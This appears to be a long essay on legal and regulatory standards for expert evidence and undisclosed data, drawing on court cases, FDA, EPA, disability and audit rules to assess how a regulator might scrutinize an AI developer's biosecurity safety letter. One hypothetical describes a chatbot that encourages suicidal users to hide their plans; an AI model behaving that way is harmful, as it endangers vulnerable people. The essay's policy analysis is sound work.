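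Criminal cases have a stricter limit because a defendant has a constitutional right to confront the prosecution's witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert could not pass on to the jury another analyst's statements about a drug test, even to explain his own opinion. Lower courts now disagree on whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report at all. Furman reports that most seem to forbid it, and his committee has postponed any change to Rule 703. A regulator is not bound by that right but faces the same practical difficulty. A senior scientist who signs the biosecurity letter for a trial that a colleague ran may be unable to explain why two participants disappeared from the results.

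Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion, and the reasons for it, before testifying to the underlying facts or data, which the expert may not have to disclose until cross-examination. The drafters wanted to end the tedious practice of reciting every assumed fact in one long hypothetical question. The rule governs the order in which a jury hears the evidence. In a civil case, the opponent has usually had the expert's report for months by trial and knows what to ask. A safety case filed with a regulator may never reach cross-examination, so a developer that followed Rule 705 alone might never disclose the data behind its expert's opinion.

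### Scotland and Australia

British judges usually trace their approach to *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a 1953 Scottish decision. A householder blamed the city's blasting for cracks in his house. The city argued that the court had to accept its expert's conclusions because no other expert had contradicted them. Lord Cooper, Scotland's senior judge, disagreed. He said that experts had to give the court the "scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions", so that the judge or jury could apply those criteria to the facts. He wrote that the parties had asked for the decision of a court and not for an "oracular pronouncement by an expert". He thought a scientist's unsupported opinion would normally carry little weight.

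In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court went further and called such evidence worthless. Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, had slipped on an icy path on her way to a client. Her expert, a health and safety consultant, testified about the risk and the grips that employers could provide for workers' shoes. The appeal judges in Scotland had thought most of his evidence inadmissible, but the Supreme Court accepted it. Lord Reed and Lord Hodge asked whether the evidence would assist the court, whether the witness had the necessary knowledge and experience, whether he was impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supported what he said. Kennedy's expert could point to published guidance and to footwear that other employers already used.

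The fourth question is hard to answer for frontier AI. A health and safety consultant can draw on decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records of novices who tried to build weapons with a chatbot's help. The biosecurity firm could be honest and highly qualified and still work in a field too young to support a confident conclusion.

Australian courts more often treat the missing explanation as a reason to exclude the opinion. In *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), a worker had fallen on her employer's stairs, and a professor testified that they were slippery. Justice Dyson Heydon of the New South Wales Court of Appeal wrote that an expert must identify the field of specialized knowledge, separate the facts observed from the facts assumed, and explain how applying that knowledge to those facts leads to the opinion. The party relying on the expert must also prove the facts. Without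 all this, Heydon reasoned, a court cannot be sure that the opinion comes from expertise rather than guesswork.

The High Court of Australia applied the same idea to a numerical estimate in *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011). Nawaf Hawchar had cut sandstone for a living and developed silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Kenneth Basden, a well-qualified engineer and chemist, estimated that a worker using an angle grinder on stone would face dust levels a thousand or more times the permitted limit. But he had seen a grinder used that way only once and had never measured the dust it produced. The court held that the evidence did not show that his expertise supported the figure, and that the figure was therefore inadmissible, not merely entitled to less weight. Hawchar kept his award because other evidence supported his claim.

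The High Court observed that a medical specialist giving a diagnosis within the specialty would often need to explain little beyond their training. Basden's figure failed because his general expertise did not extend to it. A virologist's claim that a model raises the yearly probability of an attack by 0.01% could easily fail for the same reason. Knowledge of viruses would help the virologist judge which laboratory steps are hard, but it gives no obvious basis for a number that also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

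### What the client asked for

English civil courts require the explanation in a standard report. Practice Direction 35, published by the Ministry of Justice, lists the required contents, several of which would expose weaknesses in the biosecurity letter. The expert must say who carried out any test, what qualifications that person had, and whether the expert supervised it. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarize the range of opinion and give reasons for choosing one view. Experts must also consider facts that count against their opinion and say when they lack the information to reach a definite one. If they change their mind on something material after producing the report, they must tell the parties without delay. An AI assessor under that duty would have to say so if a later trial undermined the letter.

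The report must also contain the substance of all material instructions, written or oral. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) indicates that these cover matters such as the purpose of the report, what to investigate and the issues to address. Instructions can determine a result before the expert starts work. Suppose the developer had asked the firm to test whether novices could complete one laboratory task in a single afternoon, without the model's search tool. It would be unsurprising if the firm found that the model gave no meaningful help, and a regulator could learn little from that finding about a novice who had a month. The firm could report its trial accurately and still mislead a reader who did not know what the developer had asked.

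Under rule 35.10 in the Ministry of Justice's *PART 35*, a party cannot withhold its instructions to an expert by claiming legal privilege, the protection for confidential communications with its lawyers or experts. But the court will not order the party to produce a specific instruction document, or let the other side question the expert about the instructions in court, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the summary of them is inaccurate or incomplete. This compromise protects lawyers' preparation, but the check works only if somebody already has grounds for suspicion. A regulator who sees only the firm's summary may never have such grounds, and would do better to ask for the contract or the letter of engagement itself.

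Two other rules in Part 35 help the other side examine the basis of a report. Under rule 35.6, a party can put written questions to the opposing expert once, within 28 days, to clarify the report. If the expert does not answer, the court can forbid the use of the evidence. Under rule 35.9, when one party has information that the other cannot reasonably get, the court can order that party to write it down and hand it over, with enough detail about the tests, experiments and assumptions behind it for the other side to assess its significance. An AI regulator could use both powers without holding a hearing.

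### TUI v Griffiths

Peter Griffiths suffered a serious stomach upset on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and still has long-term problems, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023). He sued the travel company TUI and had to prove that food or drink at the hotel had probably made him ill. His expert, the well-known microbiologist Hugh Pennington, reached that conclusion in a terse report and gave short answers to written questions, according to Falcon Chambers' *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd [2023] UKSC 48*.

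TUI put forward no expert evidence at the trial and did not ask to cross-examine Pennington. Nolan points out in *Tui UK Ltd. v Griffiths 2023 UKSC 48* that TUI had evidence from another microbiologist but chose not to call him. TUI's lawyer instead attacked Pennington's report in argument, for reasons that Pennington never had the chance to answer.

The trial judge agreed with TUI and dismissed the claim. She saw a huge gap between accepted facts, such as how long infections take to develop, and the conclusion that the hotel was at fault. Parklane Plowden's *Demolition of an uncontroverted expert undermines the CPR* quotes her as saying that the court "is not a rubber stamp". The High Court reversed her decision on a first appeal. According to Bond Solon's *The Uncontroverted Expert Witness*, the court reasoned that Pennington's report had serious deficiencies but substantially complied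 with Practice Direction 35, and that the question of its weight did not arise because nobody had contradicted it. The Court of Appeal then sided with the trial judge by two to one. Lord Justice Bean, dissenting, thought Griffiths had lost through an ambush.

Griffiths finally won in November 2023. In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths*, Lord Hodge (2023) wrote for all five judges that, as a general rule, a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must challenge the witness on it in cross-examination. This gives the witness a chance to explain and the judge a better basis for deciding. The rule applies to experts as well as to witnesses of fact. The trial was unfair because Pennington's report, though it should have said more, gave some reasoning, and he might have supplied the missing steps if TUI had asked.

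Doughty Street Chambers' *TUI and the 7 exceptions* lists seven exceptions to the rule. One applies to a "bold assertion of opinion in an expert's report without any reasoning to support it", as the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2025) summarizes it. A party can ask the judge to disregard such an opinion without first cross-examining the expert. Other exceptions apply when the report contains an obvious mistake, when the facts proved at trial contradict those the expert assumed, or when the expert has already had a sufficient opportunity to respond to criticism or clarify the report, for example through written questions.

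*TUI* gives some support to a developer whose expert letter no one has challenged. A regulator that sees a weakness in the letter should give the developer a chance to answer before rejecting it. Trial reports often omit steps that specialists consider too obvious to write down, and a short answer might fix the problem.

The decision does not require a regulator to accept the letter just because nobody opposed it. TUI had a lawyer and a microbiologist and the right to question Pennington, but it chose not to question him or use the microbiologist's evidence, so it was fair to hold TUI to the consequences. When nobody opposes an AI developer's letter, the most likely reason is that the procedure gave nobody else the chance to see it. If a regulator treated that lack of opposition the way the court treated TUI's, it would reward developers for filing thinly reasoned letters in private.

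It is debatable whether the biosecurity letter would count as a bare assertion. The firm mentions a trial, which is more than a conclusion alone, but gives no result that a reader could use to reach "no meaningful help". Pennington at least gave the court a medical history and incubation periods to argue about, so on balance the letter looks closer to the bare-assertion exception than his report did.

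The regulator need not settle that point, because it can ask the firm about the tasks, the scores in each group, the exclusions and the reasons for them, and the developer's instructions. It could send these questions with a deadline and say plainly that it doubts the conclusion. It could then assess any answers. If the firm refused to answer, the regulator could fairly reject the opinion, since the firm would have had a chance to respond, which Pennington never got.

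### Automated tests and the proposed Rule 707

These rules assume that a human expert gives the opinion, but much of the evidence about AI safety comes from software. A typical automated test sends thousands of questions to a model, and a second AI model often grades the answers as dangerous or harmless. If an expert relies on the grades in a report to a US court, Rule 702 applies to both the expert and the method. If a party files the grades without an expert, it is less clear that any reliability test applies.

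The proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, according to the version published for comment in August 2025 and reproduced by the National Law Review. The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Furman reports that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commentators disagreed on whether the rule was needed yet and whether a court should ever accept AI output without an expert to explain it.

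In May 2026 the committee rewrote proposed Rule 707 but did not send it forward. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from outside specialists on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes panellists struggling to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November the legal reporter Jeff Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were moving towards shelving the project. The rule remains a proposal, so no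 court has to apply it.

Its draft commentary is still useful to a regulator. It would have a judge ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output. The judge would also consider whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system, and whether the opponent has received information comparable to what a human expert would disclose. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless an expert can describe the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate.

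A low error rate can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 contain real help towards building a weapon. An automated grader that marked every answer harmless would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20. The useful figure is the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches. To check it, a regulator needs a sample of the answers and the judgements of qualified people who have read them.

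Courts elsewhere face a related problem with experts who use AI to prepare their reports. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 English family case, an expert said she had used AI only as an administrative tool and had checked all the content. Her report contained errors and stray comments from the software, including one about how well a draft would withstand cross-examination. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026), the court could not give her evidence significant weight, for this and other reasons.

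England's Civil Justice Council has since recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report, with enough information for the other side to test the method. The recommendation is not yet in force. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a proposal from Ontario's Civil Rules Committee would go further, requiring disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The prompts matter in an automated safety test because a grader prompted to flag only complete weapon instructions will pass an answer that supplies the one step a novice was missing.

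## How agencies treat conclusions whose data they cannot see

Government agencies rarely follow the courts' rules of evidence. An official deciding a benefits claim or a drug application can usually consider material that a judge would keep from a jury, and has some freedom to decide how much to demand from the experts who supply it. American agencies have used that freedom very differently. The Social Security Administration, which runs the federal disability programs, often accepts job-market figures from experts who keep their data private. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires data on individual patients before it approves a new drug, but lets a food company rely on a panel of experts that the agency may never hear about. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefly had a rule that gave less weight to health studies whose data were unavailable, and critics feared it would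 sideline some of the best evidence on air pollution.

### The expert who kept her surveys

Michael Biestek worked as a carpenter and labourer on building sites until he developed a spinal disease, hepatitis C and depression. He applied for disability benefits, claiming eligibility from October 2009. Once an applicant has shown that he can't return to his old job, the Social Security Administration must prove that he could do other work and that such jobs exist in significant numbers in the national economy. It often does this by hiring job-market specialists, called vocational experts, to testify.

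The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) recounts the hearing. The expert, Erin O'Callaghan, testified that Biestek could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that the country had 240,000 jobs of the first kind and 120,000 of the second. When Biestek's lawyer asked where she had found those numbers, she named the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her own surveys of the labour market. He asked to see the surveys, and she refused because they were part of her clients' confidential files. When he suggested that she remove the names, the administrative law judge (the agency official running the hearing) interrupted to say that she need not produce the files in any form. The lawyer asked nothing more about the basis for her numbers. Biestek won benefits from May 2013, when he turned 50 and his age counted in his favour, but not for the three and a half years before that.

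He took the agency to court. Federal courts must accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if the judges would have found differently. Despite its name, this standard is low. The evidence must be more than a "mere scintilla", and a reasonable person could accept it as adequate support for the conclusion.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had a stricter rule for vocational experts. If an applicant asked for the data behind an expert's conclusion and the expert refused, the testimony could not be substantial evidence. Biestek asked the Supreme Court to adopt that rule nationwide. He accepted that testimony without data might be sufficient if nobody had asked for the data, but argued that it became insufficient once the expert refused a request. He did not argue that experts must always hand over their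 data, which Rule 26 requires in civil lawsuits.

Six justices rejected the rule, and Justice Elena Kagan used Biestek's concession against him. She imagined an expert with excellent credentials and a record of sound testimony, who says she surveyed a range of employers and extrapolated from their answers by a well-accepted method. The expert answers every question thoroughly, and nothing else in the file contradicts her, but she never produces the surveys. Kagan thought a reasonable person could believe this expert. She then supposed that the applicant asks for the surveys and the expert declines, because they contain private information and careful redaction would take time. Since the testimony had not changed, Kagan saw no reason why it should become inadequate.

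Biestek replied that a refusal suggests the expert is hiding something, and that nobody can cross-examine her properly without the data. Kagan accepted that both points are sometimes true. An official who already doubts an expert may count a refusal against her, or even the absence of data nobody asked for. In other cases the expert may have a good reason to keep the data private, and the applicant's lawyer can still question her about how she collected and analysed them.

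Under the decision, an expert's refusal to produce her data does not automatically disqualify her testimony as substantial evidence, but it may count against her. Combined with other weaknesses, the refusal can disqualify the testimony, for instance if she has no good reason for secrecy and her testimony has no other signs of reliability. The Court did not decide whether O'Callaghan's testimony met the standard, because Biestek had asked only for the general rule. Kagan also wrote that producing the data would be best practice.

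### The dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to decide the case on its actual facts. He pointed out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no figures as specific as O'Callaghan's, so the surveys were the only possible source for her numbers, which, for all anyone could tell, "may have come out of a hat".

Gorsuch also explained why a request for the data should matter. Data that nobody requested may be missing for many innocent reasons, including that everyone already knows what they would show. But if an expert could easily supply the data and refuses a request for them, the natural inference is that they do not support her conclusion. He would have applied the Seventh Circuit's rule to experts who state only a conclusion, refuse to produce the evidence for it and do not show that the evidence is unavailable.

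Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate dissent, agreed that the testimony was insufficient. She stressed that a disability hearing has no opposing party, so the official in charge must develop the arguments on both sides. Here the official had cut off the lawyer's attempt to do so. O'Callaghan never said whom she had surveyed, how many surveys she had done or what information she had gathered. But Sotomayor accepted that an expert may have legitimate reasons to withhold data, such as a confidentiality problem that redaction cannot solve. She thought a full description of the data and methods might be enough in that case.

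The justices' views were closer than their six-to-three vote suggests. Kagan's hypothetical expert explains everything except the raw data, and Sotomayor would probably have believed her too. O'Callaghan explained almost nothing, and the majority never defended her testimony. The biosecurity letter is much more like O'Callaghan's testimony than that of Kagan's expert. The firm could change that without releasing any dangerous tasks by describing how it recruited the participants, how trained biologists performed on the same tasks, and how many people it excluded and why.

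*Biestek* also concerns how much evidence a court requires to uphold an agency's decision. The official deciding a disability case must meet a higher standard, finding that a fact is more likely than not to be true. An AI regulator reading the biosecurity letter would be in that official's position. If the regulator cited *Biestek* as a reason to believe the letter, it would be confusing the minimum evidence needed to survive court review with the amount that should persuade a careful reader.

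### Sources that somebody else can open

Later cases show how much an expert has to explain when the data stay private. Aaron Brace applied for benefits after an injury at work, and a vocational expert estimated that he could do about 140,000 existing jobs. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Brace v. Saul*, the expert started with government figures for broad groups of occupations. When asked how he got from those to numbers for particular jobs, he described "an allocation based upon weighting or re-weighting", using information that he did not identify. The administrative law judge accepted the estimate because it was so large that enough jobs would remain even if it were far too high.

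In August 2020 the Seventh Circuit sent *Brace* back. The expert had not refused to disclose anything, but his answers were useless because nobody knew what he meant by weighting. The court criticized the agency for taking a "trust me" approach and held that an unreliable estimate does not become reliable because it is large. AI developers can make the same mistake as the official if they argue that a model scored so far below a danger threshold that flaws in the test do not matter, since a wide margin is reassuring only if the test can detect the danger.

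Naming a data source can be very useful if other people can get access to it. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided *Powley v. Bisignano* (Callahan, 2026). An expert with more than 30 years' experience had named three jobs that Daniele Powley, who has multiple sclerosis and several other conditions, could do. He said that two of his job counts came from SkillTRAN, a company that sells job data. Powley's lawyer then ran SkillTRAN's program. The expert had testified to 14,700 jobs assembling fishing equipment, but the program showed 19. He had given 24,700 for jewelry preparers, which the program listed as "not applicable".

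The expert based his third figure, 39,425 eyeglass assemblers, on a business directory. The lawyer found 27 such jobs in SkillTRAN's program, along with census data showing 24,910 positions in the entire optical industry in 2014.

The administrative law judge preferred the expert's figures because of his 30 years of experience. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision because Powley had shown that the database the expert relied on gave different numbers, and the judge had to address and resolve that conflict. She had not disputed the expert's experience. Callahan did not decide whose figures were right. Without the name of the database, though, Powley would have had only her doubts to offer against the expert's testimony.

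The same court also expects challengers to disclose their methods and sources. In an earlier case, *Wischmann v. Kijakazi*, an applicant submitted six pages of printouts without the search terms, the filters or the version of the program. The court held that the agency did not have to address the printouts. Powley's lawyer, by contrast, submitted 91 pages, including descriptions of the method and the sources.

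Using the same program may not settle a dispute if the expert's inputs are missing. In the Ninth Circuit's nonprecedential decision in *Ma v. Bisignano* (2025), both sides had used SkillTRAN's program, but the expert had found 58,600 suitable jobs and the applicant, Ma, had found 24,642. The administrative law judge suggested that Ma might have used different inputs. Two of the three appeal judges responded that the administrative law judge could not tell whose inputs were correct, because the expert had not submitted his data. The third appeal judge dissented, mainly because she thought the agency had properly found that Ma could do one of the disputed jobs. In her view, there were enough jobs by either side's figures.

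Other panels have been more forgiving. In *Woods v. Bisignano* (2025), also nonprecedential, the Ninth Circuit upheld a qualified expert's estimate. The expert had used two programs, and the applicant did not dispute their reliability. Judge Nelson wrote in a separate opinion that an expert's testimony is ordinarily sufficient even if she does not disclose her method or data.

An AI assessor who relies on a public benchmark can make a conclusion much easier to check by naming the benchmark, the model version and the settings, since others can then repeat the test. Naming the biosecurity firm's trial would help much less because nobody else has the tasks or the scores, so the regulator would be in the same position as the judge in *Ma*.

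### The 2024 ruling on experts' sources

The Social Security Administration's *SSR 24-3p* (2024) has since dropped the requirement that the agency's judges find and resolve any conflict between an expert's testimony and the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old government catalogue of jobs. The agency had found this slow, and complained that courts were sending back cases over conflicts that nobody had raised at the hearing. Since 6 January 2025, when the ruling took effect, experts have been allowed to use any reliable source that is common in their profession. The agency expects them to identify their sources and explain their general approach to estimating job numbers, but "a more detailed inquiry" is "not usually required".

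The ruling gives an example of an acceptable explanation. An expert asked about fast-food workers finds that government statistics count 3,325,050 jobs in a group covering six occupations in the old catalogue. An equal split would give each occupation about 554,000 jobs. The expert says that fast-food workers are more common than the other five and estimates their number at 1,300,000, based on experience, training and observation. An applicant could look up the total of 3.3 million but could not check why the expert assigned 39% of it to one occupation. The ruling does not require the expert to provide the data behind that percentage.

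The change removed an automatic check against an outside source but added a duty for experts to explain their general approach to estimating job numbers. The old ruling did not deal with how experts make these estimates, according to the comparison of the old and new policies in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Ruling 24-3p*. *Testimony of a Vocational Expert*, the agency's instructions to its judges, tells them to presume that an expert's evidence is adequate, and treats inadequate explanations as rare. Yet the agency's *Vocational Expert Handbook* (2025) still tells experts to be ready to cite, explain and furnish their sources.

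Piemonte (2024), in *Piemonte's Perspective*, a column for lawyers who represent disability applicants, argues that the ruling implicitly tells judges to stop any questioning that is more than superficial. The ruling's text does not go that far, because applicants keep the right to question an expert fully on anything within the expert's field. His worry is still reasonable, because a judge who must work quickly and presumes the evidence is adequate has little reason to let a lawyer spend half an hour on the 39%. *Powley* and *Ma* do not show how courts will treat the new policy, since both concerned decisions from before it took effect.

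The agency defends its lenient approach by saying that it processes millions of cases a year and chooses the experts itself for their impartiality. Neither reason would do much to justify the same approach for an AI regulator, which would receive far fewer filings, each with more at stake. The developer would also usually have chosen and paid the expert.

### Drug trials and the right to reanalyse

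"Substantial evidence" is a much more demanding standard at the FDA. Since 1962, federal law has required a company to support its claims for a new drug with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court accepted that doctors' clinical impressions and poorly controlled experiments do not meet that requirement, so a doctor's belief that a drug works is not enough, however many patients the doctor has treated.

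The FDA defines an adequate and well-controlled study in its regulation 21 CFR 314.126. Researchers must clearly state their aims, plan their method of analysis, and compare treated patients with a control group, such as people taking a placebo, a different dose or an established treatment. The company has to show that the patients had the disease and that the researchers assigned them to groups in a way that limited bias. The study should also minimize bias from patients, observers and analysts, often by hiding who received the drug. The measurements must be well defined and reliable, and the analysis must be adequate to assess the drug's effect. The FDA will not consider "reports lacking the details which permit scientific evaluation", and the biosecurity letter fits that description well.

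A company also submits the results for individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can run their own analyses. It must include the full case report forms for patients who died during a study or left it because of a harmful event. FDA inspectors can visit the clinics and compare the submitted data with the original records. A company must normally notify the agency before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, which makes it harder to hide a trial that went badly. If the biosecurity firm had faced these rules, the regulator would have known about the trial beforehand and could have rerun the analysis with the two excluded novices put back in.

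The FDA's review of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) shows why access to individual cases matters. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had run a large trial called RECORD to find out whether the drug harmed the heart. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through case report forms from the trial and found patients whose heart problems seemed to be missing from the official count. The agency restricted the drug that year and required an independent re-examination of the trial. A team at Duke University then reviewed the cases again and reached results close to the original ones. This resolved much of the agency's doubt, and in 2013 it moved to lift most of the restrictions.

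Companies do not have to publish these patient records. The FDA reads them in confidence and releases its own reviews with trade secrets and personal details removed. This makes the drug system a better model for AI than requiring full publication.

The FDA's approach is expensive and depends on the agency's power to keep a drug off the market. The FDA also usually has an easier scientific question, because a trial can directly measure whether a drug lowers blood sugar, while a biosecurity trial has to use substitute tasks.

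### Food ingredients and the hired panel

The same agency runs one of the weakest disclosure systems in American safety law. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives but exempted substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts. The exemption made sense for vinegar and salt, but it also covers new ingredients if scientific evidence has convinced experts in general that they are safe for their intended use.

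A company can decide for itself that its food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe". It often convenes a panel of experts to review the evidence and sign a statement. Under a 2016 FDA rule, the company may notify the agency, which will look at the company's reasoning. But the company can also put the ingredient into food without telling the FDA that the ingredient, the panel or the statement exists.

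The FDA's regulations require evidence of the same quantity and quality as for an approved food additive, and the crucial evidence must be generally available to experts, which usually means published. In this respect the food rule is stricter than the rule for drugs, since drug companies can keep their patients' data out of public view. But the company and its panel apply the standard themselves, and no official has to check whether they applied it properly.

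In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who had made the safety assessments in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the assessments, an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made 13.3%, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consulting firm made the remaining 64.3%. None came from a standing panel independent of the company.

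Conflicts of interest were universal in the sample, but these figures do not show that the experts were wrong. The sample also includes only notices that companies submitted voluntarily, so it cannot show the quality of the assessments they kept to themselves, and a company with a weak case has less reason to submit it. A 2014 report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be marketed on the basis of undisclosed assessments.

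Tara flour, a powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, illustrates the risk. In 2022 the food company Daily Harvest used it in a lentil and leek dish, and the FDA received close to 400 reports of illness, some involving liver damage. The agency did not prove that tara flour was the cause. In 2024, two years after people had eaten the flour, it concluded that the ingredient did not meet the GRAS standard because the available evidence did not establish that it was safe.

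In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from clearing ingredients without notifying the agency. The government's regulatory agenda, published that September, listed a proposed rule to make the notices mandatory. Neither step required companies to file notices. Whether the FDA can require them without new legislation is debatable, because the 1958 law exempts these ingredients from approval and does not mention notices.

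A developer that commissions a favourable letter about its model, files it internally and releases the model would be acting much as food companies are now allowed to act. A high standard for the expert's evidence would make little difference unless the regulator knew that the letter existed.

### Air pollution and closed medical records

Demands for data can also go too far, as scientists argued when the EPA tried to write such a demand into its rules. The dispute was largely about studies like *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), by Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard. The study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied on this research when it limited fine particles in the air. The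 researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish records that could identify them.

Industry groups and some members of Congress called this "secret science". They argued that the government should not base costly rules on data that the affected companies could not check. The argument was serious, and Gorsuch made much the same one in Biestek's favor.

The EPA published its final rule on 6 January 2021, two weeks before the end of Donald Trump's first term. It applied to studies of how the risk of harm changes with dose, if they were pivotal to a major regulation or an influential scientific assessment. The agency would give a study greater consideration if its underlying data were available for independent validation. The head of the EPA could grant exemptions case by case. Like the patent rule, 37 CFR 42.65, the EPA rule reduced the weight given to evidence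 whose data were unavailable but did not exclude it.

Scientists and health groups objected that the availability of data is a poor measure of a study's quality. Long studies of human health depend on medical records, and people may refuse to take part if strangers can see theirs. Removing names does not always protect participants, because a date of death and a home district can be enough to identify someone. The objectors expected the rule to affect large studies of people most, while a company that owned its laboratory data could release them whenever that was useful.

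Their case was stronger because independent scientists had already checked the Harvard data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, had arranged for a team under Daniel Krewski to examine the original records in confidence. In its reanalysis, published in 2000, the team found the data to be of good quality and estimated the excess death rate at 28%, compared with 26% in the original study. Although the public never saw the records, the study had been checked more rigorously than most published research.

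The rule lasted less than a month. On 27 January 2021 Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, held that the EPA should not have put it into effect immediately, because it was a substantive rule and not just internal procedure. That also undermined the rule's legal authority, since the EPA had relied on a statute that covers only internal procedure. The new administration asked him to vacate, or cancel, the rule, and he did so on 1 February. No court decided whether the discount was scientifically justified.

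Trump returned to the subject in his second term with a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which covers federal agencies generally. It lists nine features of good science, including reproducibility, transparency and freedom from conflicts of interest, and requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information as far as the law allows. Agencies must consider the transparency of a study's data together with its design, peer review and other signs of quality. The order does not revive the EPA's rule or set a fixed reduction in the weight given to studies whose data are closed.

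The order is more flexible than the 2021 rule, but that flexibility could allow officials to apply it selectively. It puts senior appointees in charge of handling alleged breaches, and many scientists protested that political officials could use it to dismiss findings they disliked. An official could reject an unwelcome study with confidential records as insufficiently transparent but accept similar secrecy in a more welcome one, whereas a fixed discount would apply equally to both.

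### When the objection applies to AI

The EPA dispute gives an AI developer a respectable argument against strict disclosure rules, because such rules can suppress good evidence along with bad. The argument is right for some evidence about AI. Suppose a university team studies the private conversations of 3,000 chatbot users and finds that one model often encourages suicidal people to hide their plans. The users took part on the condition that nobody outside the team would read their messages. A regulator that gave the study little weight because it could not see the messages would be discounting a warning of serious harm over a promise the researchers had kept. The developer, meanwhile, could answer with test data that it owns and is free to disclose.

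The argument is much weaker for the biosecurity letter. The firm ran its trial to support a safety claim, so it could have told the volunteers from the start that a regulator would see their results. The Harvard researchers recruited their participants in the 1970s and could hardly have foreseen a rule from 2021. The firm could also replace the volunteers' names with codes, and the list of tasks contains no personal information. If some tasks are too dangerous to publish, the regulator could read them in confidence, as the FDA reads patient records.

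Cases are harder when a developer relies on data that somebody else controls. A government laboratory might test a model against classified information about weapons and give the developer only a one-line result. The developer cannot release data it never received, so treating this as a refusal would be unfair. The result is still hard to interpret without the tests, so the regulator should ask the laboratory directly, through officials with the necessary clearance.

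If the regulator cannot see the data either, an outside team may be able to examine them in confidence, as Krewski's did. That reanalysis took about three years, which was acceptable for a study that would guide air pollution policy for decades. AI developers replace their models within months. Such a check could be finished while the model is still in use only if the developer arranged the outside team's access before the trial began.

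## Auditors and safety engineers: who inspects the working papers

Krewski's team could recheck the Harvard air pollution study because the Health Effects Institute had arranged access to the records for that one purpose. Financial auditing has a permanent arrangement of this kind. The auditor of a company listed in the United States publishes an opinion a few pages long and keeps the supporting evidence in a file of working papers. Investors never see the file, but an inspector with legal powers may examine it.

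### What goes into the file

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' working papers. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded papers about their work. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 sets out what an auditor must record and keep.

The PCAOB standard's main test is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand from the file alone what the auditors did, when they did it, how much they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An auditor therefore cannot defend a thin file by saying that everyone on the team understood it. The PCAOB adapted this test from the documentation standard for US government audits. For the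 biosecurity trial, the equivalent reader would be a scientist who has run similar trials but has never dealt with the firm.

The file must identify the items the auditors checked. If they sampled sales invoices, for example, they can record that they started with invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it, so that someone else can pull the same invoices. Conclusions that involve more judgement need fuller records.

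Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their conclusion on any significant matter. If members of the team disagreed about an important conclusion, they must document how they resolved the disagreement, and anyone who still disagrees should put that on record. Under the same rules, the biosecurity firm would have to keep the scores of the two novices it excluded, along with any colleague's objections to excluding them.

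An auditor must finish the work before releasing the report and then close the file within 14 days. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auditor must keep the file for seven years and may not delete anything from it. Later additions need a date, a name and a reason. If someone doubts that the auditors did a piece of work, the auditors can't prove it by spoken assurance alone.

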